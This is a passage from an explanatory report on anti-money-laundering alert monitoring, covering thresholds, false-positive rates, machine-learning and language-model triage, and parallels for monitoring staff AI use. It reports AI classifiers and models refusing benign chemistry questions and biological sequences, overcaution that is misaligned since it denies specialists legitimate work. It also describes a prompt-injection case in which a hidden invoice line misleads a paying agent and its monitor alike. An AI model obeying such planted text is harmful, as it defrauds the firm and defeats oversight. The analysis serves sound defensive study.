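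A rule with few conditions flags a lot of activity, most of it innocent, while one with more conditions raises fewer alerts but misses more of the activity it should catch. US banks tend to run many scenarios with wide settings, while Swiss banks aim more narrowly. Some firms never make this choice. A technology specialist told Redhead of regular visits to mid-sized firms that had assumed the vendor's default settings were enough. TD Bank made the same assumption in 2008.

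Settings also go out of date. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some banks saw alerts from cash scenarios fall steeply while "unusual" digital activity rose, because honest customers had changed their habits. Specialists in Europe and Asia told Redhead that they could retest and recalibrate a platform within a month, but that approval could take two or three more. Under the FFIEC manual, managers should document the reasons for each threshold, limit who can change it, and have someone independent check that the system works.

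Below-threshold testing provides some evidence about whether a threshold is too high. Suppose over three months, 2,000 customers made three or more cash deposits that fell outside the scenario only because the amounts were between $5,000 and $7,000. The bank picks 200 of these customers at random and has analysts investigate them as if they were real alerts. Ideally, the analysts do not know which cases come from the test, since they might take a case less seriously if they knew the system had not flagged it.

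If the analysts would have reported 6 of the 200, or 3%, the bank can estimate that it missed about 60 reportable customers among the 2,000. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 130. The bank should then compare the 3% with the share of ordinary alerts that lead to a report. If that share is 4%, customers just under the line are nearly as suspicious as customers just above it, and the threshold mostly limits the workload. Lowering it to $5,000 would produce about 60 more reports a quarter but also 2,000 more alerts, which helps explain why a bank short of reviewers might stop testing, as U.S. Bank did.

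Even if none of the 200 customers deserved a report, the true share could be as high as 1.5%, or 30 of the 2,000.

Banks rarely test far below the line. The Wolfsberg Group describes the usual test as lowering the existing threshold by about 10%, here from $7,000 to $6,300, and considers it unlikely to improve detection much. It would rather banks used these reviews to try entirely different models. Even a wide test can find only more of the same pattern. A launderer who buys money orders, or deposits a little at each of several banks, would not come near this threshold or appear in the sample.

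Banks also test above the line by simulating a higher threshold and checking which past reports they would have lost. Suppose that requiring four deposits instead of three would remove 500 alerts a year and one SAR. Many banks would keep all 500 alerts because they expect a supervisor to object to the lost report. The Wolfsberg Group criticises this policy of leaving no SAR "behind" and argues that it makes systems raise too many alerts. The group consists of banks with an interest in lighter rules, but its argument is plausible, since one lost report can block a change that would spare many innocent customers. TD Bank's managers did the opposite and refused changes that would add false alerts.

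### Where the 90 to 95% figure comes from

People who work in AML often say that 90 to 95% of alerts are false. The claim appears in research papers, consultants' reports and advertising, usually with a reference, but the references provide little evidence for it.

In a typical paper, *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026), Tariq and Hassani, researchers at ING Bank and Eindhoven University of Technology, write that on average 95% of automatically generated alerts are false positives. They cite Bonderud's *The most mind-blowing money laundering statistics of 2023* (2022), a blog post from Persona, a company that sells identity checks. That number does not appear in the text of the post, though it may be in one of the graphics.

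*End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* (Furst, 2017), a guest post on a software vendor's site, attributed the range of 90 to 95% for false alerts to a report by the accounting firm PwC. This was probably a 2010 paper on tuning monitoring systems, which Redhead also cites. In a later document on compliance costs, PwC put the average between 90% and 99%.

Redhead gives a wider range of about 70% to 95%. The table behind it combines estimates from EY, PwC, Bain and McKinsey. The PwC estimate comes from the 2010 paper, so the top of Redhead's range does not independently confirm the popular figure. The interviews are better evidence, although the interviewees had presumably also heard that figure many times. People in banks, consultancies and technology firms most often put the false-positive share at 80% to 90% and said it had barely changed in decades.

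All four consultancies sell help with compliance, and software vendors have a reason to stress the old systems' faults. But banks and consultants have repeated similar numbers for over a decade, and PwC's *EMEA AML Survey 2024* (2024) found that high volumes of false positives and backlogs of alerts persisted in Britain. It is safe to say that most alerts from conventional systems are false, but the evidence does not support a precise figure of 95% or a single figure for all banks.

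Differences between business lines are one reason. Redhead also collected conversion rates, meaning the share of alerts that lead to a report to the authorities. The general range was 2% to 10%, although two interviewees had seen 20% to 30% from conventional systems. A 2018 EY survey found large differences within banking:

| Business line | Alerts that led to a report |
|---|---|
| Capital markets | 0.2% |
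| Wealth management | 1% |
| Corporate banking | 5% |
| Retail banking | 14% |

A bank's overall rate therefore depends heavily on which businesses it runs. When branch and office staff refer cases themselves, 50% to 60% lead to a report. Staff have usually talked to the customer and ruled out the obvious innocent explanations before referring anyone, whereas software passes on everything that fits the pattern.

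The false-positive share and the conversion rate need not add up to 100%. The industry usually defines a false positive as an alert that investigators find neither unusual nor suspicious. Some activity is unusual enough for the bank to update the customer's file but not suspicious enough to report. A bank could therefore have 70% false positives and a 10% conversion rate, with the remaining 20% of alerts being unusual but not reported.

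### Reports are not proof, and nobody counts the misses

Even a perfectly recorded conversion rate would not measure precision. A bank can file a SAR on reasonable suspicion, without proof of a crime, and defensive filing adds reports that the bank itself has doubts about. If analysts became more nervous, the conversion rate would rise even if the scenarios were no better. The rate can also understate precision, because an analyst can close an alert on a real launderer who has a plausible story, and the bank will count that alert as a false positive.

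Such mistakes are easier to correct in other kinds of monitoring. When a bank approves a fraudulent card payment, the cardholder usually complains. When a name matches a sanctions list, someone can check whether it belongs to the listed person. But one investigator told Redhead that "launderers don't leave a calling card," and police seldom tell a bank whether its suspicion was right.

Missed laundering is even harder to count. No victim reports it, launderers have reason to hide it, and the evidence may be split among several institutions. The FFIEC manual acknowledges that no bank can detect and report all illicit activity. Banks can check whether their monitoring missed cases that staff or the police brought to them, but those cases include only laundering that somebody noticed. The detection rate for money laundering is therefore unknown, both for the industry and for any single bank.

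### The arithmetic of rare misconduct

Three numbers determine precision. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

**precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)**

The numerator is the share of all customers who are guilty and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all customers who are innocent and flagged.

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, 0.1% of whom launder money, and its system flags 80% of the launderers and 2% of the honest customers. The system then flags 800 of the 1,000 launderers and 19,980 of the 999,000 honest customers. Of the 20,780 alerts, 3.85% are true, or about one in 26.

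The assumed system is quite good. It catches most launderers and flags only 2% of honest customers, and a flagged customer is about 38 times as likely to be laundering money as the average customer. Its precision is low because there are 999 honest customers for every launderer. In systems like this one, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than improving detection does. Catching every launderer would raise precision only to 4.8%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 7.4%. To make half the alerts true, the bank would have to cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of 25, to 0.08%.

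A precision of 3.85% is within Redhead's range for conversion rates, but this does not confirm the assumptions, because a much lower detection rate could produce the same precision. If 8,000 of the customers were laundering, not 1,000, and the system still flagged only 800 of them, the detection rate would be 10% instead of 80%. With almost the same false-alarm rate, the bank would still see 20,780 alerts, 800 of them true, but it would be missing 7,200 launderers instead of 200.

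Researchers who build test data for laundering detection choose similar base rates. In the synthetic datasets that Tariq and Hassani used, between 0.05% and 0.12% of transactions are illicit. These are shares of transactions, not customers, and they reflect what specialists find plausible rather than rates measured at banks.

### The same arithmetic for AI prompts

If a large firm's staff send 2,000,000 prompts a day and 1 in 20,000 is deliberate misuse, such as an employee extracting client data to sell, there are 100 bad prompts a day. A filter that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest raises 90 true alerts and about 2,000 false ones, a precision of 4.3%. The filter's false-alarm rate is 20 times lower than the bank's in the previous example, but the misconduct is also 20 times rarer, so the precision is nearly the same.

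Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 200 false alerts a day and raise the precision, the share of alerts that are real, to 31%. An error rate that low is hard to achieve for software that has to interpret free text.

Careless data sharing is probably much more common than deliberate theft. If 1 prompt in 100 contained customer details that should not be there, the original filter would raise 18,000 true alerts and 1,980 false ones, so its precision would be 90%. The table compares the examples, and every rate in it is an assumption.

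| Example | Base rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundering, 1,000,000 customers | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 2% | 800 | 19,980 | 3.85% |
| Deliberate misuse, 2,000,000 prompts | 1 in 20,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 2,000 | 4.3% |
| The same, with a better filter | 1 in 20,000 | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| Careless sharing, less common | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 1,800 | 1,998 | 47% |
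| Careless sharing, more common | 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 18,000 | 1,980 | 90% |

The share of false alerts is therefore likely to differ among a firm's AI monitoring rules. Rules against careless sharing could be right most of the time. Their main problem would be volume, and because nobody can investigate nearly 20,000 alerts a day, an automatic block or warning suits them better. Rules against deliberate misuse are likely to produce mostly false alerts, as AML rules do, and these are the alerts that can lead to an accusation.

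Firms are also better placed than banks to measure what they miss, at least for common misuse. In the last example, about 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged prompts would contain customer details, so someone who read a random 3,000 of them could expect to find about three. Only about 1 unflagged prompt in 200,000 would involve deliberate misuse, so someone would have to read about 600,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The firm can plant test prompts instead, but these measure detection only of the kinds of misuse the testers thought of.

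### Error rates of filters and classifiers

The simplest filters look for patterns of characters, and their false alarms resemble those of the cash scenario. A data-loss rule for Social Security numbers might search for any nine digits in a row. US bank routing numbers also have nine digits, so in a bank this rule would flag many harmless payment instructions. Card numbers are easier to identify because the last digit depends on the others, so a rule that checks it can discard about nine in ten random numbers of the right length.

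Keyword searches of staff messages also raise false alerts. A broker's supervisor might want to see every message that promises "guaranteed" returns, but the same word appears in the standard warning that returns are not guaranteed. If the search excludes the exact text of that warning, it will still flag every other innocent use of the word.

Reviewers can often check alerts of this kind conclusively, which is an advantage over AML alerts. For example, a reviewer can look up whether nine digits belong to a customer, much as an analyst can confirm a sanctions match. The firm can then adjust the rule based on its actual precision, which a bank cannot calculate for laundering alerts.

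AI developers use classifiers, which are models trained to recognise harmful requests by their meaning instead of by fixed words. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a test of much harder questions written by specialists. The paper calls these figures "false-positive rates", but they are not comparable with the AML industry's 95%, because they are shares of questions and the 95% is a share of alerts.

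If chemists at a drug company sent 10,000 harmless prompts a day, the lower rate would produce 150 false alerts and the higher one about 2,600. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which the paper takes as a sign that the problem is limited ability rather than a flaw in the method. It also found that the classifiers refused no significant share of ordinary user traffic. This can coexist with the false-alert rates on chemistry prompts because few ordinary users ask graduate-level chemistry questions.

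*BioFirewall* (August 2026), an outside test, found a similar problem in biology. It measured how often AI models refused to deal with biological sequences, including both toxins and benign sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the benign sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. The uncertainty ranges, roughly 33% to 43% and 4% to 9%, do not overlap, so the difference between these two models from the same company is much larger than chance would explain. A refusal is not quite the same as an alert, since a model may decline for reasons other than having identified a danger, but the effect on a biologist with a harmless sequence is much the same.

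According to the paper's figures, Sonnet 5 refused toxins 2.2 times as often as benign sequences, and Opus 4.8 refused them 11.5 times as often. The corresponding ratio in the laundering example was 40. If 1 in 100 of a laboratory's sequences were dangerous, only about 2% of Sonnet 5's refusals and 10% of Opus 4.8's would involve a dangerous one.

These tests concentrate on subjects close to real danger, where errors are most likely, and a bank's everyday prompts about spreadsheets and meetings should cause far fewer. But banks also employ specialists who work on these subjects. An AML analyst may ask an assistant how launderers split cash deposits, and a fraud investigator may paste in a scam message and ask how it works. Like the restaurant owner, they will keep setting off the rule because the pattern is part of their job. A firm that wants to know its false-alarm rate should test its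 filters on these teams' prompts separately, since an average over all staff would hide the problem.

### Audits of access to patient records

Hospitals have for years monitored staff for a related misuse, opening the records of patients they are not treating. This rule tests for the offence more directly than the cash scenario does, because a hospital can check whether the employee who opened a record is on the list of people responsible for that patient, while a bank has to guess at a purpose from amounts and dates. The rule can still raise a false alert, for example when a nurse covers for a colleague and nobody updates the list.

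*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* reports a trial at one hospital system involving 444 employees whom monitoring had flagged for unauthorised access. Of these, 219 received an email warning on the day of the incident and 225 did not. Over the first seven months of 2018, 4 of the warned employees (2%) reoffended, compared with 90 of the others (40%). The unwarned employees committed 326 further violations, more than a quarter of them within ten days.

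The trial was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, though the gap is very large. It measured what happened after a flag, not how often flags were wrong, so it gives no false-positive share to compare with banking. It does bear on how precise an alert has to be. An email costs almost nothing to send, and an employee with a good reason for opening the record loses a minute reading it, so a hospital can tolerate many false alerts. So could a bank that automatically warns someone who pastes a customer's details into a prompt. A bank that suspends the employee over the same alert needs to be right far more often.

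## What machine learning changed

A cash scenario tests three or four hand-written conditions, while a machine-learning model can weigh hundreds of facts about a customer, using weights learned from past cases. Banks hoped that models would raise fewer false alerts and find laundering that simple rules miss. Some banks report far fewer false alerts. The evidence that models find more laundering is much weaker, mainly because the past cases they learn from are the banks' own suspicions rather than proven crimes.

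Machine learning models have not replaced rules everywhere. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025) cites a 2024 industry study that described the switch from rules to machine learning as more an aspiration than a reality. According to the Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, Dutch banks have some experience of running models, but their analysts still take part in every decision to file a report.

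### Ranking alerts, scoring customers and searching networks

| Use | Inputs | Training labels | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking alerts that rules have raised | The alert, the customer's file, recent transactions, results of earlier alerts | Whether analysts reported similar alerts | An order for review, or a list of alerts to close | Cannot recover anything the rules missed |
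| Replacing rules with a learned score | The same kinds of data, but for all customers | Past reports, internal escalations or closed accounts | A risk score; a high score raises an alert | Repeats past decisions, with uneven coverage of different crimes |
| Finding suspicious groups | Who paid whom, when and how much | Accounts already marked as illicit, or none | A group of linked accounts | Includes innocent people who dealt with a launderer |

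**Ranking alerts.** Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, built a model for DNB, Norway's largest bank, to select which transactions analysts should investigate. They started with 1,767 facts about each transaction. All but 51 summarised the sender's and receiver's previous two months, such as the total paid in each currency and the number of cash deposits. The rest included age group, nationality, past bankruptcies, and how often the customer's earlier transactions had led to an alert or a report. Past alerts and reports are a sensible input, but using them could raise the score of a customer whom the rules once flagged by accident.

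The model was a set of decision trees. A small tree might test whether most of the money is cash and then whether the account is new. The software adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it, and combines their answers into a probability that the bank would report the transaction. This method, called gradient boosting, remains common in AML research because it works well on tables of mixed data.

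Tariq and Hassani suggest running their model on the payments that a bank's rules flag, to remove false alarms. This can save analysts a great deal of work, but it cannot raise the detection rate above that of the rules, because a payment the rules let through never reaches the model.

A bank can replace rules with a model that scores every customer and raises an alert when the score is high. Google Cloud (2023) launched such a product, which calculates one risk score per customer from transaction patterns, links to other customers and the bank's identity records. The model can combine signs that are each too weak to trigger a rule, such as slightly more cash than usual and new payments abroad.

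The drawback is that a bank can't tell which kinds of laundering the model covers by reading it, as it can with a rule for structuring. According to the Dutch Banking Association, a single general model gives a bank less control over individual risks, so the bank has to test separately how well the model detects each one. Some banks train several smaller models, each for one kind of laundering. This reduces the risk that a general model improves on average while getting worse at detecting a crime that few past reports mention.

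A launderer can spread money from one account to ten others and then gather it in a twelfth. Each payment may look ordinary even when the whole pattern looks suspicious. *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (2025) tested a search for such patterns on data from Alipay, the Chinese payment service, with about 49 million accounts and 34 million transactions. Of 100 groups of accounts the search found, 59 consisted mostly of accounts Alipay had recognised as illicit. Another 39 contained at least one such account, and two had nothing to do with laundering.

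The method is right 98% of the time if a group needs only one illicit account to count as laundering, and 59% of the time if most of its accounts must be illicit. The lower figure matters more to the other people in the 39 groups where some accounts, but not most, were illicit. These people may be a launderer's landlord or customers. The test doesn't measure how many laundering groups the method missed.

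More complicated network models are not always better at picking out individual accounts. *TRACK*, a paper by Lim, Tae and colleagues for a conference in February 2027, compared 16 methods, including on a real interbank network of about 450,000 accounts. The measure was average precision, which is 1 when every flagged account ranks above all the others and close to the base rate, here about 0.013, when the order is random. The paper's new model scored 0.672, but boosted trees that used only a summary of each account scored 0.648, ahead of all the established network models. About 95 of the new model's top 100 accounts had taken part in a flagged transaction, although one of the parties to such a transaction may be innocent.

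### What a model learns from past reports

A model needs examples labeled guilty or innocent. Banks seldom learn who was guilty, so they use their own past decisions as labels. In *DELATOR* (2022), a model built on data from the Brazilian digital bank Inter, customers were labeled "suspicious" if the bank's AML team had reported them to the authorities.

Suppose a bank unknowingly has 1,000 launderers as customers. Of these, 600 use cash and 400 use false invoices.

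1. The bank's rules cover only cash, and they flag 300 of the launderers.
2. Analysts report 200 of them and close the other 100 alerts because the customers have plausible explanations.
3. The bank trains a model with those 200 as guilty and everyone else as innocent, so it labels 800 launderers as innocent.
4. It then tests the model on customers labelled in the same way. A model that reproduced the labels perfectly would seem to make no mistakes, and would find 20% of the launderers.

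The model may do somewhat better than its labels, because some of the 300 cash launderers whom the rules missed will resemble the 200 whom analysts reported and may get high scores. But the test will count those high scores as false alarms, so the bank may reject a model that correctly identified launderers. The 400 who use false invoices are harder to catch, because the model has no example of their crime labeled as guilty.

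*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) uses the example of police searches to show when a model inherits human bias. The model can correct some of the officers' prejudice if developers train it on whether the people searched were carrying contraband, but it tends to repeat that prejudice if they train it to predict whom officers searched, or assume that everyone not searched was carrying nothing. AML models usually have both faults, because developers train them on analysts' decisions and treat unreported customers as innocent.

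Analysts' decisions are also inconsistent. *Accurate, Data-Efficient Learning from Noisy, Choice-Based Labels for Inherent Risk Scoring* (2018) notes that investigators often have to sort customers into "high" and "low" risk but disagree about what "high" means. An analyst may also flag a customer to be careful, and *AMLgentex* (2025) describes how such a flag becomes a false example of guilt in the training data.

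The labels used to train a model can rest on thin evidence. In *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026) trained models on claims at Fremtind, one of Norway's largest insurers. Their data included 148 claims from 2020 to 2025 that Fremtind had refused and reported as suspected laundering. Public court records show no laundering prosecution in any of these cases. In one of them, Fremtind doubted that a customer could have afforded goods worth about $90,000, but the investigator decided not to ask for the bank statements that might have settled the question. Fremtind pays 99.9% of claims without investigation, and those claims are labelled legitimate.

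The number of investigations also rose and fell for reasons that may have been unrelated to crime, such as staffing and pressure from regulators. A model could have learned to recognise periods when investigators were busy instead of suspicious claims. Goldar and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing legitimate claims from roughly the same periods.

Jullum and colleagues defend using reports as labels by arguing that, because the legal duty is to report suspicion, suspicious behaviour is what the bank wants to predict. This is a good argument if the aim is to do the same job with less work, but it does not help a bank that wants to know whether it is catching more launderers.

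Labels from outside the alert system help more. A bank can use the cases that branch staff and police bring to it, or investigate a random sample of customers with no alerts. Goldar and colleagues partly solved the problem another way, by adding about 3,400 claims that the insurer had investigated for fraud but not for laundering. These claims resembled laundering cases closely enough to improve the model considerably.

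### What banks and insurers have measured

HSBC is the best-known case of a bank using a learned score in daily work. It developed its system with Google and put it into production in Britain in the second half of 2021, and in Mexico and Singapore a year later, according to Celent's *HSBC*, a consultancy report that Google hosts. HSBC says in *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* that it finds two to four times more financial crime than before, with 60% fewer false positives.

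HSBC measured these figures itself, using its previous system as the baseline. Google Cloud's product page, *Anti Money Laundering AI*, repeats them with the note "As measured by HSBC". HSBC helped to create the product and Google sells it, so neither is disinterested, though HSBC has the records needed to make the comparison.

The wording also varies. The bank writes of "financial crime", while the product page has "confirmed suspicious activity", which is presumably what investigators concluded and not what a court found. And Google Cloud elsewhere describes the 60% as a reduction in all alerts, not in false ones. The difference is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose the old system raised 1,000 alerts, of which 50 were suspicious, and the new one finds 100 to 200 suspicious cases:

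| Meaning of "60% fewer" | False alerts | All alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 60% fewer false alerts | 380 | 480 to 580 | 21% to 34% |
| 60% fewer alerts of any kind | 200 to 300 | 400 | 25% to 50% |

Either result would be a large improvement for analysts and innocent customers, but the bank could still miss most laundering. If the old system found 5% of the laundering at the bank, a system that found three times as much would still miss 85%. Celent describes the benefit as a "material improvement" in the number of alerts and in the share that became SARs. It also reports that analysing 24 months of past activity in Britain now takes a few days instead of about a month.

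Research on real data is more transparent about its methods, but it usually tests systems on past cases instead of following one in use, and the firm's own staff often take part. The table shows the HSBC figures alongside the Norwegian tests.

| Firm | Who measured | Baseline | Fewer alerts? | More laundering found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC, in daily use | The bank | Its previous system | 60% fewer, by either definition | Two to four times as many suspicious cases; misses unknown |
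| DNB, past transactions | Norwegian Computing Center and bank staff | The bank's alert system | Better ranking, so fewer alerts for the same number of reports | Measured only against the bank's own reports |
| Fremtind, past claims | Insurer's staff and outside researchers | Existing rules; the insurer withheld the margin | Not measured; the test fixed the number of reviews | About 65% of the insurer's own reported cases |

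Jullum and colleagues trained the model on DNB transactions up to June 2016 and tested it on those from the following six months. The test set contained 147 reported transactions, 2,410 that had raised alerts but not led to reports, and 2,410 ordinary ones that nobody had investigated. The model did better than the bank's system on a measure designed for the comparison.

They also found that leaving out either kind of innocent transaction could make the model worse, probably because a model trained only on reports and ordinary payments learns what sets off an alert, not what persuades an analyst to report it. However, they chose to use equal numbers in the test. Ordinary payments vastly outnumber alerts in practice, so the share of correct alerts in such a test would not hold at a bank.

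At Fremtind, Goldar and colleagues assumed that staff could review the 2% to 6% of claims that a model ranked highest. Choosing claims at random would have caught about 4% of the reported laundering. A model trained only on the laundering cases caught 53%, and one also trained on fraud investigations caught 65%. The second model's results ranged from 57% to 74% over four consecutive periods.

Catching 65% of the laundering cases still takes a lot of reviewing. If the ranking worked equally well on all 2.5 million legitimate claims in the data, Fremtind would have to review the top 4%, or 100,000 claims, to find about 96 of the 148 laundering cases. That is roughly one case per thousand claims reviewed, though the reviews would also turn up many fraud cases. Fremtind now investigates only about 0.1% of claims, so it would need either a much quicker check or many more people. It would gain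 time, however, because the model ranks a claim as soon as the customer submits it, when the insurer can still refuse to pay.

### Tests on synthetic data

Banks cannot publish customers' transactions, so many researchers use synthetic data, which software generates with laundering patterns inserted. Every label is then correct, so researchers can count the laundering a system missed.

In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) designed a monitoring system for phone payments in Rwanda. They had no Rwandan data, so they used SAML-D, a synthetic set of 9.5 million transactions with 17 kinds of laundering. They kept the most recent 1.4 million transactions for testing, of which about 1,697 were laundering. They compared boosted trees with simple rules that flagged very large payments and payments between countries.

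At a strict threshold the model raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were right, a precision of 0.89. The rules raised more than 152,000 alerts. From this, Nahimana and Gaba calculate that the model would reduce investigators' work about a thousandfold. But the model also caught only 64 laundering transactions, while the rules caught 525. They report how much the model catches at looser thresholds as well, which allows a fairer comparison:

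| System | Alerts | Laundering caught | Laundering missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 152,464 | 525 (31%) | 1,172 | 0.3% |
| Model, strict threshold | 72 | 64 (4%) | 1,633 | 89% |
| Model, top 1% of transactions | about 14,300 | about 236 (14%) | about 1,461 | 1.7% |
| Model, top 5% of transactions | about 71,300 | about 580 (34%) | about 1,117 | 0.8% |

The model catches slightly more than the rules with a little under half as many alerts, but more than 99% of its alerts are still false. That is a real improvement, but far from a thousandfold one. A bank that reported only the precision of 89% would hide a detection rate of 4%.

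Nahimana and Gaba also tried anomaly detectors, which look for unusual transactions and need no labels. In their test, the weakest detector found a single laundering transaction in about 130 alerts, and the best found about 43 in 160. This is probably because many unusual payments are innocent and competent launderers try to make their transactions look normal.

They warn that the numbers do not transfer to real payment systems. Synthetic data has no missing records or mistaken reports, and its simulated launderers do not change their methods when the monitoring changes. It also contains only the kinds of laundering that its designers thought of, so testing a model on it cannot show that the model would find a new kind. The simulation covered about ten months, which is too short to show how a model's performance holds up over time.

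Synthetic data can also make the task too easy. The model that scored 0.672 on a real interbank network scored 0.998, almost perfect, on one synthetic set and 0.467 on another. Tariq and Hassani's results also depend heavily on the data. Their model found 70% to 72% of illicit transactions in synthetic sets where about 0.1% of transactions were illicit, but only 26% to 31% where the share was about half that. Their one real dataset records phishing on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, not laundering at a bank.

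### Language models as first reviewers

The methods above mostly work with numbers. A language model can also read the customer's file, an analyst's old notes and the bank's policy, and write an explanation. This makes it a candidate for the first review of alerts, where people now spend much of their time.

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, designed such a reviewer. For each alert, a search tool collects a small set of evidence: the reason for the alert, relevant transactions, customer details, policy passages and similar past cases. The language model then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, cites by reference number the items that support its reasons, and lists any evidence that contradicts them or is missing.

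Software then checks that every cited item exists and that amounts and dates match. If any check fails, the language model has to try again. The system also tests the model's reasons by changing the evidence. For example, if the model cited payments to a risky company as a reason to escalate, the system removes those payments and runs the case again. If neither the recommendation nor the reasons change, the payments were probably not the real basis for the recommendation.

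Torres and colleagues tested the design on synthetic data, mainly a set of 20,000 alerts modelled on those of a Danish bank:

| Reviewer | Escalated alerts that were suspicious | Suspicious alerts escalated | Citations that existed | Explanation sentences that the cited evidence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold | 18% | 78% | – | – |
| Boosted trees | 42% | 66% | – | – |
| Network model | 46% | 71% | – | – |
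| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 62% | 54% |
| Language model with evidence bundle | 49% | 73% | 96% | 83% |
| The same, with altered-evidence checks | 53% | 75% | 98% | 88% |

The language model did slightly better than the other methods when it had the evidence bundle. Without the bundle, it was less accurate than boosted trees, and more than a third of its citations didn't refer to anything. The study does not name the language models it tested, so its figures are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 could do. The gain from better evidence is more likely to hold for newer models than the exact scores are.

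The full system failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts. That might be acceptable if a person reads the alerts it doesn't escalate, but not if the bank closes them automatically. About one in eight sentences in its explanations lacked support in the evidence cited. An unsupported sentence can do more harm than a bare score, because a busy analyst may accept a fluent explanation without opening the file. When the researchers removed an important piece of evidence, the explanation did not change as it should have about a quarter of the time.

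The altered-evidence check can show that an explanation is consistent, but not that it is true, because the system uses a set of rules or a small scoring model to determine whether a changed answer is right. Torres and colleagues recommend running the system alongside human reviewers on real past alerts before relying on it.

### Would a model understand prompts better than payments?

A payment record shows that $48,000 moved from one company to another but not why, while a prompt may state its purpose. If an employee writes "put every client with over $1 million into a spreadsheet and send it to my personal email", a language model given the firm's written policy can recognise the problem without a threshold or a past example. This is the best reason to expect AI-use monitoring to do better than AML monitoring. Developers' classifiers already judge some harmful requests by their meaning,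 though their error rates vary greatly by subject.

Many prompts are less revealing. "Sort these clients by assets" is worrying if the adviser who typed it has just resigned, but only the personnel system records the resignation. In the test by Torres and colleagues, adding the evidence bundle raised the share of correct escalations from 31% to 49%. The test used laundering alerts in synthetic data, but it supports the idea that a prompt monitor will need access to job roles, permissions and the confidentiality of documents, and that a firm loses much of the advantage if it gives the monitor only prompts.

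The objection with the most evidence is that labeled cases are scarce, which has limited AML models at real institutions. Fremtind, which has hundreds of thousands of customers, collected 148 laundering cases in six years. A firm with a few thousand employees might confirm only one or two cases of deliberate data theft a year. A language model can work from a written policy without training examples, but the firm still needs confirmed cases to find out how many the model misses.

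Careless sharing is easier to train a model to detect, because reviewers can confirm it and quickly build up reliable labels. The insurer's experience with fraud cases suggests that these labels could also help detect theft. But a model trained mostly on careless employees may miss a thief who takes more care. If the firm then disciplines the people the model flags and uses those decisions as new labels, it will have the same problem as the banks.

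**Changing use** is a plausible worry with less direct evidence. Fremtind's results on insurance claims varied by up to 17 percentage points between periods. Insurance claims change slowly, whereas staff can start using an AI tool in a new way within a week of an update. A monitor tuned on short questions to a chatbot may do badly on an agent's log of 200 actions. A firm can partly address this by retesting the monitor whenever it adds a tool or changes a model.

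**Shared errors** have no close parallel in AML, where a launderer and a bank's monitoring software do not make the same mistakes for the same reasons. A firm may use one language model to do the work and another to check it, or the same model for both. Developers train many of these models on similar text with similar methods, so the checker may make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

Suppose an AI agent pays suppliers, and a fraudster sends it an invoice with a hidden line stating that the finance director has approved a new bank account. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and Torres and colleagues also list it as a risk for AML reviewers. The agent treats the approval as real and pays into the new account. The monitor then checks the payment against the same invoice, finds the same approval, and raises no alert.

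Errors of this kind could make a monitor look much better than it is. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 wrong actions in a year and the monitor misses 5% of the misuse in the firm's tests. If the two make mistakes independently, 50 wrong actions go unnoticed, but if whatever misled the agent also misleads the monitor half the time, 500 do. The firm's tests would still show a 5% miss rate if they used examples that people had made up rather than ones that had fooled the agent.

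The AML studies cannot show how common this is, because none of them tested one model checking another's conduct. A firm can measure it by collecting its agent's actual mistakes and counting how many the monitor catches. Using a monitor from a different developer may help, as may showing it the agent's actions without the documents that could have misled the agent. For the most serious actions, a simple rule is safer. For example, a rule that blocks any payment to a new bank account until a person has phoned the supplier works regardless of what is written on the invoice.

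## Human review of alerts

In most firms, a person decides what to do about each alert the software raises. That takes time, and the software can easily raise more alerts than the staff can review. Some firms let alerts queue for months, others set the software to raise fewer, and employees at one broker faked the reviews.

### What a review involves

The first analyst to review the furniture importer's alert sees which scenario raised it and compares the payments with the customer's file to judge whether a business of this type and size would normally deal with these countries. The analyst then looks through recent payments and the notes on any earlier alerts, and may search for the foreign company online.

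If the analyst finds no innocent explanation, the alert becomes a case for an investigator. If the investigator recommends a SAR, someone drafts it, a second person reviews it and one or more managers approve it. The Bank Policy Institute's *Request for Comments Regarding Reports by Financial Institutions of Suspicious Transactions* (2024), a joint letter from the large-bank lobby group and four other trade associations, argues that official workload estimates leave out much of this.

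Most alerts never get past the first analyst. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 US banks that together reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. A 2018 paper from the institute calculated that 42% of cases led to a SAR, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020), a law firm bulletin. Together these figures imply that roughly 10 of every 100 alerts become cases and 4 lead to a SAR.

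Estimates of the time this takes differ by a factor of more than ten, mainly because they count different work:

| Estimate | Time | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
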